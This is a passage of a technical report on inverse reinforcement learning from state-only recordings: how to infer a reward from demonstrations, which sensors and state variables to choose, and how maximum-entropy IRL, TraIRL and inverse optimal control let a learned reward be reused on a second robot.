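# Inferring a reward from recorded state trajectories and reusing it to control another robot

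## What inverse reinforcement learning is and what it starts from

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function, a numerical score for situations, from the behaviour of someone who is presumably trying to keep that score high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward and a program searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Roboticists are interested in IRL because good behaviour is often easier to show than to score with a formula. In a demanding version of the problem, the record contains only the positions, angles and speeds that sensors measured while a person or machine performed a task, and the goal is for a different robot to perform the same task with its own motors.

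### The terms, on one pole

Uchibe and Doya's patent *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, first filed in 2014, describes an experiment that this report uses as a running example. Seven people each tried to swing a pole up and hold it upright by moving its base left, right, up and down. A trial ended once the pole had stayed up for three seconds, or after 40 seconds if it hadn't. Each person had 15 trials with a 73 cm pole and 15 with a 29 cm pole.

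The *state* $x$ is the set of variables that describe the situation at one moment. For the pole, the six variables are its angle and angular velocity, the horizontal and vertical position of the base, and the base's speed in each direction. An *action* $u$ is what the person does at that moment, here a push on the base. The *dynamics* $P(y \mid x,u)$ give the probability of the next state $y$ given the present state and the action, which depends on gravity, friction and the length of the pole. A pair $(x,y)$ of successive states is a *state transition*. A *policy* $\pi(u \mid x)$ is the person's rule for choosing a push in each state (roughly, get the base back under the pole).

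A *reward function* $r(x)$ scores states. Uchibe and Doya work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. One of the costs in their pendulum simulation is $1-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle from upright. It is 0 when the pole is upright and 2 when it hangs straight down. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. In the simulation $\gamma$ is about 0.94 per step of a hundredth of a second, so a cost one second away counts for about 0.3% as much as a cost now.

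The *value function* $V(x)$ is the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from state $x$ onward. Take a pole ten degrees off upright. Its reward is the same whether it is swinging back or falling away, but its value is higher in the first case. Under the best possible policy the value function satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(x) = r(x) + \gamma \max_u \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x,u)}\left[V^*(y)\right],$$

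and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, explain how to read a policy off it: in each state, look one step ahead and take the action that leads to the best expected value. The equation also makes clear why anyone would single out the reward for reuse. The dynamics $P$ sit inside $V^*$ and inside the choice of action. Swap the long pole for the short one and both change, while $r(x)$ can stay as it was.

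A person who maximised reward exactly would never make a push even slightly worse than the best one, but real people do. *Entropy regularisation* allows for this by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward at each step. The unique optimal policy then has the form $\pi(u \mid x) \propto \exp(\beta Q(x,u))$, where $Q(x,u)$ is the value of making push $u$ now and acting well afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours better pushes. If two pushes differ by 1 in $Q$ and $\beta$ is 2, the better one is about seven times more likely. Because the worse one is still possible, a clumsy push in the recording is consistent with the person pursuing the reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of model for driving and navigation data, which they call noisy and imperfect.

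Uchibe and Doya use a closely related formulation. Their demonstrator incurs a cost for each state, plus a penalty for steering the system away from its *baseline transitions*, which an uninformed random policy would produce. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero only when the two are identical.

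### The inverse problem and its surplus of answers

Forward reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward under which that behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Because the method needs successful runs, Uchibe and Doya excluded the two of their seven participants who never managed to balance the pole.

Inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous because many rewards fit the same demonstrations. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Adding a constant $C$ to the reward of every state adds $C/(1-\gamma)$ to every value and doesn't change which policy is optimal, but only if the task never ends. If an episode ends when the pole falls, a large enough negative constant makes dropping the pole immediately the best policy.

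Control engineers also found in the 1960s that many objectives can explain the same behaviour. Kalaba and Bellman (1963) published an early version of the inverse problem in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed what engineers still call the inverse optimal control problem: given a control law (a policy), find every performance index (a cost summed over the run) for which that law is optimal. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) point out that the problem is trivial without restrictions, since a suitable loss function makes even an unstable system "optimal". Kalman therefore considered only linear dynamics, a linear control law, quadratic costs, a single control variable and directly measurable states. To learn what people optimise when they steer a machine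 by hand, Obermayer and Muckler ran the calculation on published mathematical models of human operators. They judged the data inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea that people optimise something.

Kalman started from a complete control law, which nobody has for a person with a pole. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought the problem into machine learning and partly removed that requirement. They first characterise all the rewards for which a known policy is optimal. The last of their three algorithms needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. Many rewards fit, so they prefer one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse policies. They rightly present this as a heuristic, since there is no particular reason to expect a demonstrator's real reward to be the one with the widest separation.

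Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn from an expert without resolving the ambiguity. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, and they search for a policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. Such a policy gets about as much reward as the expert whatever the true weights are, so the method doesn't need to find them. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, from courteous to deliberately hitting other cars. Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced every style.

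The fitted weights reflected the intended preferences less clearly. The courteous driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, but the weights for the two were 0.0078 and 0.0077. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. This does no harm as long as the learned policy runs in the same simulator, but it matters a good deal if someone discards the policy and uses the weights to optimise a new one on another robot.

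### Copying the actions or copying the aim

The main alternative to IRL is *behaviour cloning*, which doesn't infer a reward. An engineer collects pairs of states and actions from the demonstrator and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. Gammelli and colleagues say the method is simple and widely used. They also describe its best-known weakness, which is that small errors accumulate until the robot reaches states the demonstrator never visited, where the policy has no training data to guide it. If the second robot is a copy of the first and the recording includes the commands, cloning is often sensible to try first.

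A policy cloned from one pole or body may not work on another. The time an upright pole takes to fall grows with the square root of its length, so the 29 cm pole falls about 1.6 times as fast as the 73 cm one, and a policy cloned from the long pole would push too late on the short one. If the second body is a robot arm, the person's push may not correspond to any command the arm can execute. The cost $1-\cos\theta$ applies unchanged to either pole and either body, and forward learning can find new pushes for each. Uchibe and Doya similarly argue that classical imitation fails in new situations because it only reproduces the movements it was shown.

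The hope that a reward will transfer to another robot has to be tested. Abbeel and Ng call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but they describe this as a presupposition of the field of reinforcement learning, and their experiments never moved a reward to a second body. The transfer could fail if, for example, the person keeps the base near the middle because the arm reaches comfortably from there. A program given only the recording may well infer that the middle is rewarding in itself, and a robot with a longer reach would then stay there for no reason.

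### From a recording to a second robot

With those reservations, the whole procedure has three stages.

1. Sensors record the demonstrator's state transitions. For the pole this amounts to a table in which each row holds six numbers for the present state and six for the state one time step later. The method of Uchibe and Doya does not need unbroken trajectories, so rows from different trials can go into the same table; their datasets held 300 samples.
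2. A program estimates a reward function and a value function from the table. Many earlier methods do this by proposing a reward, solving the forward problem for it, comparing the result with the demonstration and starting over, which is slow. Uchibe and Doya avoid the loop by estimating how much likelier each transition is under the demonstrator than under the baseline, and then fitting both functions to that ratio.
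3. Forward reinforcement learning on the target robot takes the estimated reward and finds a policy suited to that robot's own dynamics.

The patent includes a drawing of the equipment, which is ordinary. A sensor system sends data to a computer with a processor and memory, and the computer passes its result to an output such as a display or a controller. The sensor system could be a camera with image-processing software or a set of displacement, velocity and acceleration sensors. Uchibe and Doya write that the result can also be "transferred to another system, such as another robot".

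In a second drawing, which shows the robot case more closely, a demonstrator steers one robot through a task, a computer estimates the cost and value functions, and controllers for several different robots receive both. *Robotic Control Using Direct Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a page where the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) offers the method for licensing, describes the same sequence. In both descriptions, the record contains actions as well as states, but the estimation step uses only the states. Both also pass on the value function with the cost, but the value function is less reusable because it depends on the first robot's dynamics. For a robot with different dynamics, it is at best a starting point, and the new controller has to work out its own value function.

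The experiments that Uchibe and Doya report are the simulated pendulum and the seven people with their poles. No second robot learns from a recovered cost in either, so the drawing does not show an experimental result. The patent's legal claims cover predicting which web articles a reader will choose, with the topics of the articles as the states, and the robots appear only in the description.

### Why the record holds only states

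Behaviour cloning needs actions, but the most plentiful recordings of skilled behaviour do not contain usable ones. Motion capture records the positions of a person's joints but not the muscle forces that moved them. With video, someone first has to extract the positions from the images. Logs from another machine may include motor commands, but these are commands for that machine's motors. Gammelli and colleagues note more generally that a robot may be unable to execute a human expert's actions directly. Abbeel and Ng also assume demonstrations that are plain sequences of states, so the state-only setting is older than the recent interest in learning from video.

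One could try to reconstruct the missing actions. If the masses of the pole and the base are known, the force on the base can be calculated from the recorded accelerations using Newton's laws. This force is roughly the person's push, but the second robot still needs its own motor commands to produce a push, and the best push for it may be different.

Leaving out the actions makes it hard to distinguish the effects of the person's choices from what would have happened anyway. When the recorded pole tips a little further, the person may have let it go on purpose to gain swing, or gravity may have pulled it down despite the person's efforts. To separate the two, a program needs either a model of the dynamics or baseline transitions to show how the system moves when nobody is steering it with a purpose.

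Effort is also hard to see in the table. People avoid violent pushes partly because they are tiring, but the table records only the resulting smooth motion of the base. A reward that depends only on the state can explain this smoothness only as a preference for low base speeds, and that preference would be transferred along with the task even to a robot whose motors never tire.

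## Recording the demonstration and choosing the state variables

Whoever sets up the recording chooses which state variables each row of the table contains, and no fitting method can later recover a variable that wasn't measured. This choice also largely determines whether a second robot can use the inferred reward. For example, a reward defined on elbow angles can't be used by a robot without an elbow.

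### Sensors

When the demonstrator is a robot, encoders in its joints measure the joint angles, and a program can calculate the tool's position from the angles and the lengths of the links. *Modular Robot Control with Motor Primitives* (2025) calculates the tool's velocity from the joint velocities and the robot's Jacobian, a matrix that relates small joint movements to movements of the tool.

People don't have encoders, so a laboratory can film markers on the body with motion-capture cameras or have the person wear trackers. *DexRoam* (2026) compares a headset and five body-worn trackers with a system that needs no trackers. Inertial units, which measure acceleration and rate of turn, need no line of sight, but a program has to integrate the acceleration twice to get a position. *Real-Time Numerical Differentiation of Sampled Data Using Adaptive Input and State Estimation* (2023) points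 out that integrating a constant sensor error once gives a ramp, and integrating random noise gives a random walk. After the second integration, a constant error of only 0.01 m/s² makes the estimated hand position wrong by half a metre within ten seconds. Inertial units are therefore better for measuring turning and tilt than location. But an engineer can strap the same kind of unit to a person and to a robot, and *A Unified Inertial Encoder for Human and Humanoid Motion* (2026) describes a network for both kinds of body that can take readings from 12 units at 200 Hz.

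Cameras with tracking software can follow the object as well as the hand, but their measurements jitter. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) reports that the jitter of visually tracked handheld devices differs from that of joint encoders and is relatively larger during slow movements. Adding jitter of 0.9 mm and 0.35 degrees per axis to robot recordings lowered a learned model's predicted speed by 38%, or by 63% without a step that rounds off small fluctuations.

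Many inverse reinforcement learning methods learn a reward by telling demonstrations apart from other data. If a camera records the person and encoders record the comparison data, the method may separate the two by their jitter, and the fitted reward will then favour jittery motion. Recording both with the same equipment is safer.

### The sampling interval and the noise in velocities

Three of the pole's six variables are velocities, which most sensors don't measure directly. The usual solution is to subtract each position from the next and divide by the time between them. *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026) does this for recordings of a robot's tool and gives 30 to 60 samples a second as the typical rate.

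Differencing amplifies noise. Suppose each position reading has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and readings come every $T$ seconds. A velocity contains two such errors, so its variance is $2\sigma^2/T^2$. An acceleration combines three readings with weights 1, −2 and 1, whose squares add up to 6. Verma, Almuhaihi and Bernstein (2025), in *What is a Relevant Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Numerical Differentiation?*, derive the resulting errors:

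$$\text{velocity error} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{T}, \qquad \text{acceleration error} = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{T^2}.$$

An angle sensor might have an error of 0.001 radians, about a twentieth of a degree. Differencing its readings at 100 samples a second gives a velocity error of 0.14 radians per second, which may be tolerable. Differencing again gives an acceleration error of about 24 radians per second squared, while a 73 cm pole leaning ten degrees accelerates at only about 3.5.

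Sampling more slowly reduces the noise but makes the velocity estimate lag, because a difference gives the average velocity over the interval $T$, which is behind the current velocity by $aT/2$, where $a$ is the acceleration. The two errors balance at $T \approx 1.7\sqrt{\sigma/a}$. For the leaning poles, treated as uniform rods on a still base, this gives about 35 samples a second for the long one and 56 for the short one. *Entropy production and non-Gaussianity of fast processes at weak damping* (2025), a physics paper on a jittering particle, also warns that sampling too finely makes the velocity estimate worse. It uses the central difference, which subtracts the previous reading from the next one. This halves the noise and removes most of the lag, but it requires the next reading, which a finished recording already contains. A robot computing its velocity while moving would have to wait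 for that reading, so its velocities may lag slightly behind those in the recording.

Differencing also correlates the errors in neighbouring rows. An angle reading that is too high makes one velocity too high and the next too low, and a state transition contains both. This pattern could look like a person repeatedly correcting their speed. Baseline transitions from the same sensor, differenced in the same way, contain the same pattern, so comparing the demonstration with them should largely cancel it.

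Timing errors between sensors can also misplace objects relative to the arm. If the camera's clock runs 30 milliseconds behind the arm's, a cup moving at half a metre per second appears 15 mm from where it was when the arm took its reading, and the hand seems to pass through it. The engineer has to put all readings on one clock and interpolate them to common times before forming any transitions.

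The discount factor also depends on the second robot's time step. A factor of 0.94 per hundredth of a second becomes about 0.81 per step for a controller that runs at 30 Hz. People also tend to move faster than robots under remote control, and *ImMimic* (2025) aligns recordings of the two using the ratio of their durations. Stretching a recording in time doesn't change a reward for positions, but a reward for velocities needs rescaling, or the robot will earn it only by moving at human speed.

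### When one measurement is not a state

IRL requires a state that, together with the action, is enough to predict the next state as well as the full history would. A pole's angle alone doesn't meet this requirement, because a pole at ten degrees could be falling or rising.

Adding the differenced velocity fixes this case. A more general fix is to include recent history. *CHAMP* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, uses an encoder network that takes ten frames at a time from a 30 Hz recording. Each frame contains 29 joint positions, their differenced velocities and the body's orientation relative to the first of the ten frames. Using relative orientation makes the data independent of which way the robot was facing, but it also removes the body's initial tilt, which a reward for balance would need.

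A Kalman-type filter can also reduce the effect of noisy readings by combining them with a rough model of the motion to keep a running estimate of both position and velocity. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives a fuller list of state variables for a robot arm: joint angles, joint velocities, the object's pose (its position and orientation), the target, the state of the tool, the distances between these, and the previous command. The assumed noise is ten times larger for the velocities than for the angles. A state-only recording can supply everything on that list except the command.

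Some hidden variables need a new sensor or a human label. The recorded history may be enough to infer a cup's weight, if the arm sags when lifting it. The stage of the task can be harder to infer. A hand hovering over a table looks the same before fetching the lid and after putting it back, and a reward that doesn't distinguish these stages would give the robot credit for hovering.

### What the missing actions cost

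Even a complete state leaves out the action. For a robot with a motor at every joint, this may not matter. If $q$ is the vector of joint angles and $u$ the vector of motor torques, the motion follows

$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + G(q) = u,$$

where $M$ describes the inertia of the links, $C$ the forces that arise from their rotation, and $G$ gravity. Given the motion, the left side yields exactly one torque. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, use this equation to argue that imitation without actions is almost as good as imitation with them on such robots, even with a little randomness in the dynamics.

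In other systems several actions fit the same transition. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, mention robotic hands with more joints than the task requires, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. They measure the resulting gap. Let $\rho_\pi(x,u)$ be the discounted frequency with which a learner visits state $x$ and takes action $u$, and $\rho_E$ the same for the expert. Let $\rho(u \mid x,y)$ be the probability that action $u$ was behind a transition from $x$ to $y$. The *inverse dynamics disagreement* is the left side of

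$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_\pi(u|x,y)\,\|\,\rho_E(u|x,y)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_\pi(x,u)\,\|\,\rho_E(x,u)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_\pi(x,y)\,\|\,\rho_E(x,y)\big).$$

The identity comes from computing the divergence over triples $(x,u,y)$ in two ways. Learner and expert share the same dynamics, so $y$ adds nothing once $x$ and $u are known, and the total equals the divergence over $(x,u)$. The total also equals the divergence over transitions $(x,y)$ plus the remaining divergence in the actions given those transitions. A learner can therefore match the expert's transitions perfectly, which makes the divergence over transitions zero, and still act differently.

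The disagreement vanishes if only one action can cause each transition, or if the learner and expert choose among equivalent actions in the same proportions, but a state-only record does not enforce the second condition. Yang and colleagues varied the number of equivalent actions in a grid world where an agent could, for example, walk or jump to the next square. They compared GAIL, an imitation method that uses the expert's actions, with GAIfO, its state-only counterpart. The two scored the same with one action per move, and the difference between their scores grew as the number of actions per move increased.

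Results from simulated robots conflict. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, Yang and colleagues report 3,250 points for GAIL and 1,021 for GAIfO. Cheng and colleagues report 3,230 and 3,252, and attribute the earlier gaps to unstable training and details such as input normalisation. Their explanation is convincing for Hopper, because the physics cannot account for a gap that better training removes. However, they did not test Ant, a four-legged robot on which Yang and colleagues found the largest gap (5,509 for GAIL and −1,415 for GAIfO). They also use an equation of motion that has no term for contact. When a finger presses on a table, a range of torques produces the same lack of movement because the table pushes back.

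Both analyses assume that the learner and expert have the same dynamics. A robot with a different body couldn't reuse the demonstrator's commands anyway, so leaving them out of the recording only removes evidence about the demonstrator's preferences.

Several methods try to recover the actions. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) describes one of them, behaviour cloning from observation. The robot first moves about and learns which of its own commands lead from one state to the next, then labels the demonstration with those commands. It can copy the labelled commands, but they contain no information about the person's effort.

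Without any labels, the problem has no unique solution in general, because different mixtures of deliberate action and outside causes can produce the same change (*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, 2026). In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) shows that several demonstrators can help if each has a distinct policy, all face the same dynamics, and the record identifies each demonstrator. Seven people using the same pole might meet these conditions. The method distinguishes the actions but doesn't name them, so a small amount of labelled data is still needed.

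### Preferences that leave no trace

A reward on transitions, unlike one on single states, can in principle penalize effort if a program can calculate the forces from the recorded accelerations. In practice, those accelerations are very noisy unless heavily smoothed. Muscle effort is even harder to infer because a person can tense the muscles on both sides of the elbow at once, which is tiring and stiffens the arm without moving it.

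Grip force is the clearest example of a variable that recorded positions miss. In kinesthetic teaching, a person guides the robot's fingers by hand. *KineDex* (2025) notes that the recorded fingertip positions are the same however hard the person presses, so a policy that only tracks them touches the object without applying useful force. *DexForce* (2025) solves this by also recording the force and converting it into a target position inside the object, which is deeper for a stronger push. A compliant finger moving toward that target presses about as hard as the person did.

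Suppose the second robot has to pick up a glass. If IRL inferred its reward from object positions alone, the reward registers a grip that is too loose, because the glass falls, but not one that is too tight until the glass breaks. An engineer who cares about how tightly the robot grips has to measure grip force or write that preference into the reward by hand.

### Variables that both bodies share

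A second robot can reuse a reward only if it can evaluate that reward. One way to make this possible is to define the reward on a small set of shared variables, $r(x) = \bar r(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ computes the shared variables from the full state and each robot has its own version of $\phi$. For pouring, $\phi$ might return the pose of the jug relative to the cup. A six-joint arm and a seven-joint arm compute this pose from different readings, but they can use the same $\bar r$.

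Object pose is usually the safest state variable, followed by tool pose and, for walking machines, torso motion. Joint angles transfer only between similar bodies. A recording can also leave out too much. If a person raises an elbow to avoid a lamp and the recording contains only the hand, the detour looks like a preference for curved paths.

Another approach is to convert the human motion into the robot's coordinates before fitting anything. In *DexRoam*, the converted trajectories were about as smooth as those of remotely controlled robots, so conversion need not add much jitter. However, the converted data are specific to one robot.

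### Learning the shared variables from crippled ants

Choosing $\phi$ by hand requires knowing which features of the state matter to the task. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) learns $\phi$ from demonstrations of the same task under different conditions. Its main example is the simulated Ant. The expert runs with legs 1 and 2 disabled in one source task and with legs 0 and 3 disabled in the other, and the target ant has a different pair disabled. The legs move differently in each case, but the torso moves in much the same way.

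The method, TraIRL, uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses data into a short code and a decoder network reconstructs the data from it. All source tasks share one encoder, which compresses the ant's 27 state variables into 16 numbers. Each source task has its own decoder, so details specific to one set of legs can be stored in the decoder instead of the code. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's codes from those of a learning agent, which trains the encoder to keep the information that distinguishes skilled running. TraIRL then fits a small reward network to the codes so that an agent that maximises the reward visits them about as often as the expert does. On the target, forward reinforcement learning uses the encoder and the reward without any demonstrations.

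With 50 state-only trajectories from each source, the best competing method under the target's true reward was I2L, a state-only imitation method designed for changes in dynamics.

| Target | TraIRL | Best rival | Expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half Cheetah (a two-legged runner), no legs disabled | 5,835 | 4,513 | 6,420 |
| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,918 | 2,585 | 3,369 |
| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 3,157 | 2,618 | 3,591 |

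Gui and Doshi changed one state variable at a time to see what the code had captured. The code changed most with the forward speed of the torso in Ant and of the front tip in Half Cheetah. These benchmarks mainly reward forward speed, so an engineer would have chosen roughly the same variables.

The variety of sources was essential. A reward learned only from a Half Cheetah with its rear leg disabled scored 533 when the front leg was disabled instead, compared with the expert's 5,499. Transfer can still fail with several sources. TraIRL scored 152 against the expert's 1,655 when the target ant could use only leg 0, which had been disabled in both sources. One demonstration on the target raised the score to 1,397. A reward for torso speed alone should still have worked on this ant, so the code evidently still contained information about the legs.

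The scores also depend heavily on a setting that controls how strongly training smooths the discriminator. At the published value of 10, Half Cheetah scored 5,835 on the target, but at 5 it scored 3,989, below the rival's score. At 1, the value that gave the best results on the source tasks, it scored 3,228. Ten is a common default, so there is no reason to suspect that anyone picked it by looking at the target. But someone with a new robot and no true reward to check against could not know that the default was right.

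Two experiments tested larger changes than disabled legs. In the first, Gui and Doshi transferred the reward from Ant to Half Cheetah, which has only 17 state variables, by training a new encoder for the second body. Half Cheetah scored 5,379 with one demonstration on the target, and 4,822 with no demonstration but with high forward speed specified as the goal. In the second, a simulated arm learned from feeding a person and then had to scratch an itch. The learned reward alone scored −20.1, and adding a hand-written bonus for reaching the itch raised this to −3.8, close to the expert's −1.2. The transferred reward therefore helped with how to move, but a person still had to specify the new goal.

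Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) measure this limit more precisely in a follow-up, *ConTraIRL*. They find that TraIRL reaches 96 to 98% of the expert's score when only the dynamics change, but 50 to 57% when the target combines familiar dynamics with a goal that never occurred with them. Their new method encodes dynamics and goal separately and reaches 93 to 97%. It needs a label for the stage of the task at every moment, and a fifth of the states from one expert run on the target. Without those target states, its score on Half Cheetah falls to 4%. Another option is to record the source under more conditions, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which ones.

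All of these results come from simulators, which supply every state variable without noise. On real equipment the choice comes down to something like this:

| Variable | Usual sensor | What it can reveal | Does a second body have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object pose | Camera with tracking, motion capture | The goal of the task | Yes |
| Tool or hand pose | Joint encoders and geometry, worn trackers | Path, approach, clearance | Usually, within its reach |
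| Torso speed and tilt | Motion capture, inertial units | Pace of travel, balance | Most walking robots |
| Joint angles and velocities | Joint encoders, motion capture | Posture, manner of moving | Only similar bodies |
| Grip or contact force | Force or touch sensors | Care with fragile things | Only with such sensors |
| Stage of the task | Human labels, history | Order of the steps | Yes, if something detects it |
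| Muscle effort | Muscle sensors | Dislike of strain | No |

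## Fitting a reward when the dynamics are known

Repeatedly proposing a reward and checking it against the recording requires a model of the dynamics. With this model, a program can compute what else the demonstrator could have done. Uchibe and Doya avoid this procedure.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues describe the best-known form of this loop in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like Abbeel and Ng, they write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r(x) = w^\top f(x)$. A feature is a number computed from the state, such as the height of the pole's tip or the distance between a jug and a cup. The engineer picks the features, and the program finds the weights $w$. If $f_\tau$ is the sum of the features along a path $\tau$, the path's total reward is $w^\top f_\tau$.

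Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over paths as evenly as those averages allow. Any other choice would add a preference that the data do not support. With deterministic dynamics the result is

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w^\top f_\tau)}{Z(w)},$$

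where $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path whose total is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times likelier.

The best weights make the recorded paths as likely as possible. The logarithm of a path's probability is $w^\top f_\tau - \log Z(w)$, and the gradient of $\log Z(w)$ is the average of $f_\tau$ over the model's own paths. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

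$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde f - \sum_x D_w(x)\, f(x),$$

where $\tilde f$ is the demonstrators' average feature total and $D_w(x)$ is the number of visits to state $x$ that the model predicts with the current weights. If people spend more time near the goal than the model predicts, the weight on being near the goal goes up. With deterministic dynamics the log-likelihood has no false peaks, so small steps along the gradient lead to the best fit.

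The demonstrators' term $\tilde f$ can be computed from the recorded states without actions, but only if the features depend on states alone. The learner's term takes more computation, because computing $D_w$ requires a model of the dynamics and a new solution of the forward problem after every change to the weights.

### One update on three squares

Suppose a row has three squares called left, middle and right. A demonstrator starts on the left and makes two moves, each either a step to a neighbouring square or a pause, so five paths are possible. Three of the four recorded paths are left, middle, right, and the other is left, left, middle. Each square has its own feature, which equals 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere. Feature totals are therefore visit counts, and each weight is the reward of one square.

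All weights start at zero, which makes the five paths equally likely. The update adds the difference between the two visit counts to the weights, with a step size of 1.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Demonstrators' average visits | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Model's visits, all weights zero | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Difference, which becomes the new weights | −0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
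| Model's visits with the new weights | 1.43 | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| Next difference | −0.18 | −0.16 | 0.34 |

The total reward is now 0 for the path left, middle, right and −1.65 for pausing twice on the left. The first path's probability rises from 20% to 41%. The next update lowers the middle square's reward, because the model now predicts more visits to that square than the demonstrators made.

Repeated updates converge to equal weights for the left and middle squares and a weight 2.48 higher for the right square. The path to the right then has a probability of 75%, as in the recordings. The middle square has no more weight than the left one, even though every demonstrator visited it, because the only way to reach the right square in the model is through the middle.

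Listing the paths works for two moves, but a hundred moves give more than $10^{38}$ paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid the list with two passes. The backward pass starts at the end and computes, for each state, the sum of $\exp(\text{reward})$ over all paths that continue from it, using the sums of the neighbouring states. The ratios of these sums are the action probabilities. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses those probabilities to add up the expected visits.

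### Taxi drivers, and what to do about luck

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. GPS traces record only states, although on a road network two successive road segments reveal the turn. The map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The drivers had different destinations, but the method used one set of weights for all of them.

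On 7,403 trips not used for training, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72.4% for always predicting the fastest route. The gain over the best competing IRL model was only about one percentage point. However, the weights were easy to interpret because they could be rescaled to give a penalty in seconds for each kind of turn and road.

Road networks are nearly deterministic and robots often are not. For random dynamics the 2008 method multiplies each path's exponential by the probabilities of its transitions. This is an approximation that holds if randomness has little effect on behaviour. Otherwise it gives extra probability to paths that earned a high reward by luck, as if the driver had chosen the luck. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, describe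 the later correction, maximum causal entropy IRL. It computes

$$Q(x,u) = w^\top f(x) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x,u)}[V(y)], \qquad V(x) = \log \sum_u \exp Q(x,u),$$

and the demonstrator chooses actions with probability $\exp(Q(x,u) - V(x))$. This is the entropy-regularised policy from the pole example with $\beta = 1$. The expectation over $y$ averages out luck, and the person controls only the action.

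### Inverse optimal control for continuous motion

Tables of states soon become impractical for robots. Dividing each of the pole's six variables into 20 intervals already gives 64 million states. Roboticists therefore often use a modern form of Kalman's inverse optimal control, which replaces the table with a trajectory optimiser. Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, give the usual form. The inner problem finds the cheapest trajectory for given weights,

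$$\tau^*(w) = \arg\min_\tau \sum_k w_k C_k(\tau) \quad \text{subject to the dynamics and limits},$$

and the outer problem looks for the weights that bring this trajectory closest to the recorded one:

$$\min_w \; \lVert \tau_{\text{rec}} - \tau^*(w) \rVert^2, \qquad w \ge 0, \quad \textstyle\sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The terms $C_k$ might be duration, acceleration or distance from an obstacle. The weights have to add up to 1 because multiplying them all by the same positive factor would not change the optimal trajectory.

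This form can fit a penalty on effort from recorded states alone. The outer problem compares only states, and the inner optimiser computes the forces or accelerations that its own trajectory requires. An engineer can therefore estimate how heavily to penalise acceleration to reproduce the recorded smoothness, without differencing the noisy positions twice. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by the accuracy of the model that links forces to motion.

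This approach takes a lot of computing time because the outer search usually has no gradient to follow, so it tries many sets of weights and solves a complete control problem for each. A faster family of methods skips the inner problem. It inserts the recorded trajectory into the mathematical conditions for an optimum and picks the weights for which the trajectory violates them least. Dahmani and colleagues object that this does not ensure that the optimal trajectory under those weights is close to the recorded one, which is usually the goal.

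Their own method keeps the inner problem but calculates how the optimal trajectory shifts when the weights change. If the cost terms are smooth and some technical conditions hold, the optimal trajectories for all possible weights form a smooth surface, and the search can follow that surface downhill. On recorded human arm movements, the method was at least as accurate as the two-level search and took about a quarter of the time. The experiments didn't include a robot.

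### A walking cost for HRP-2

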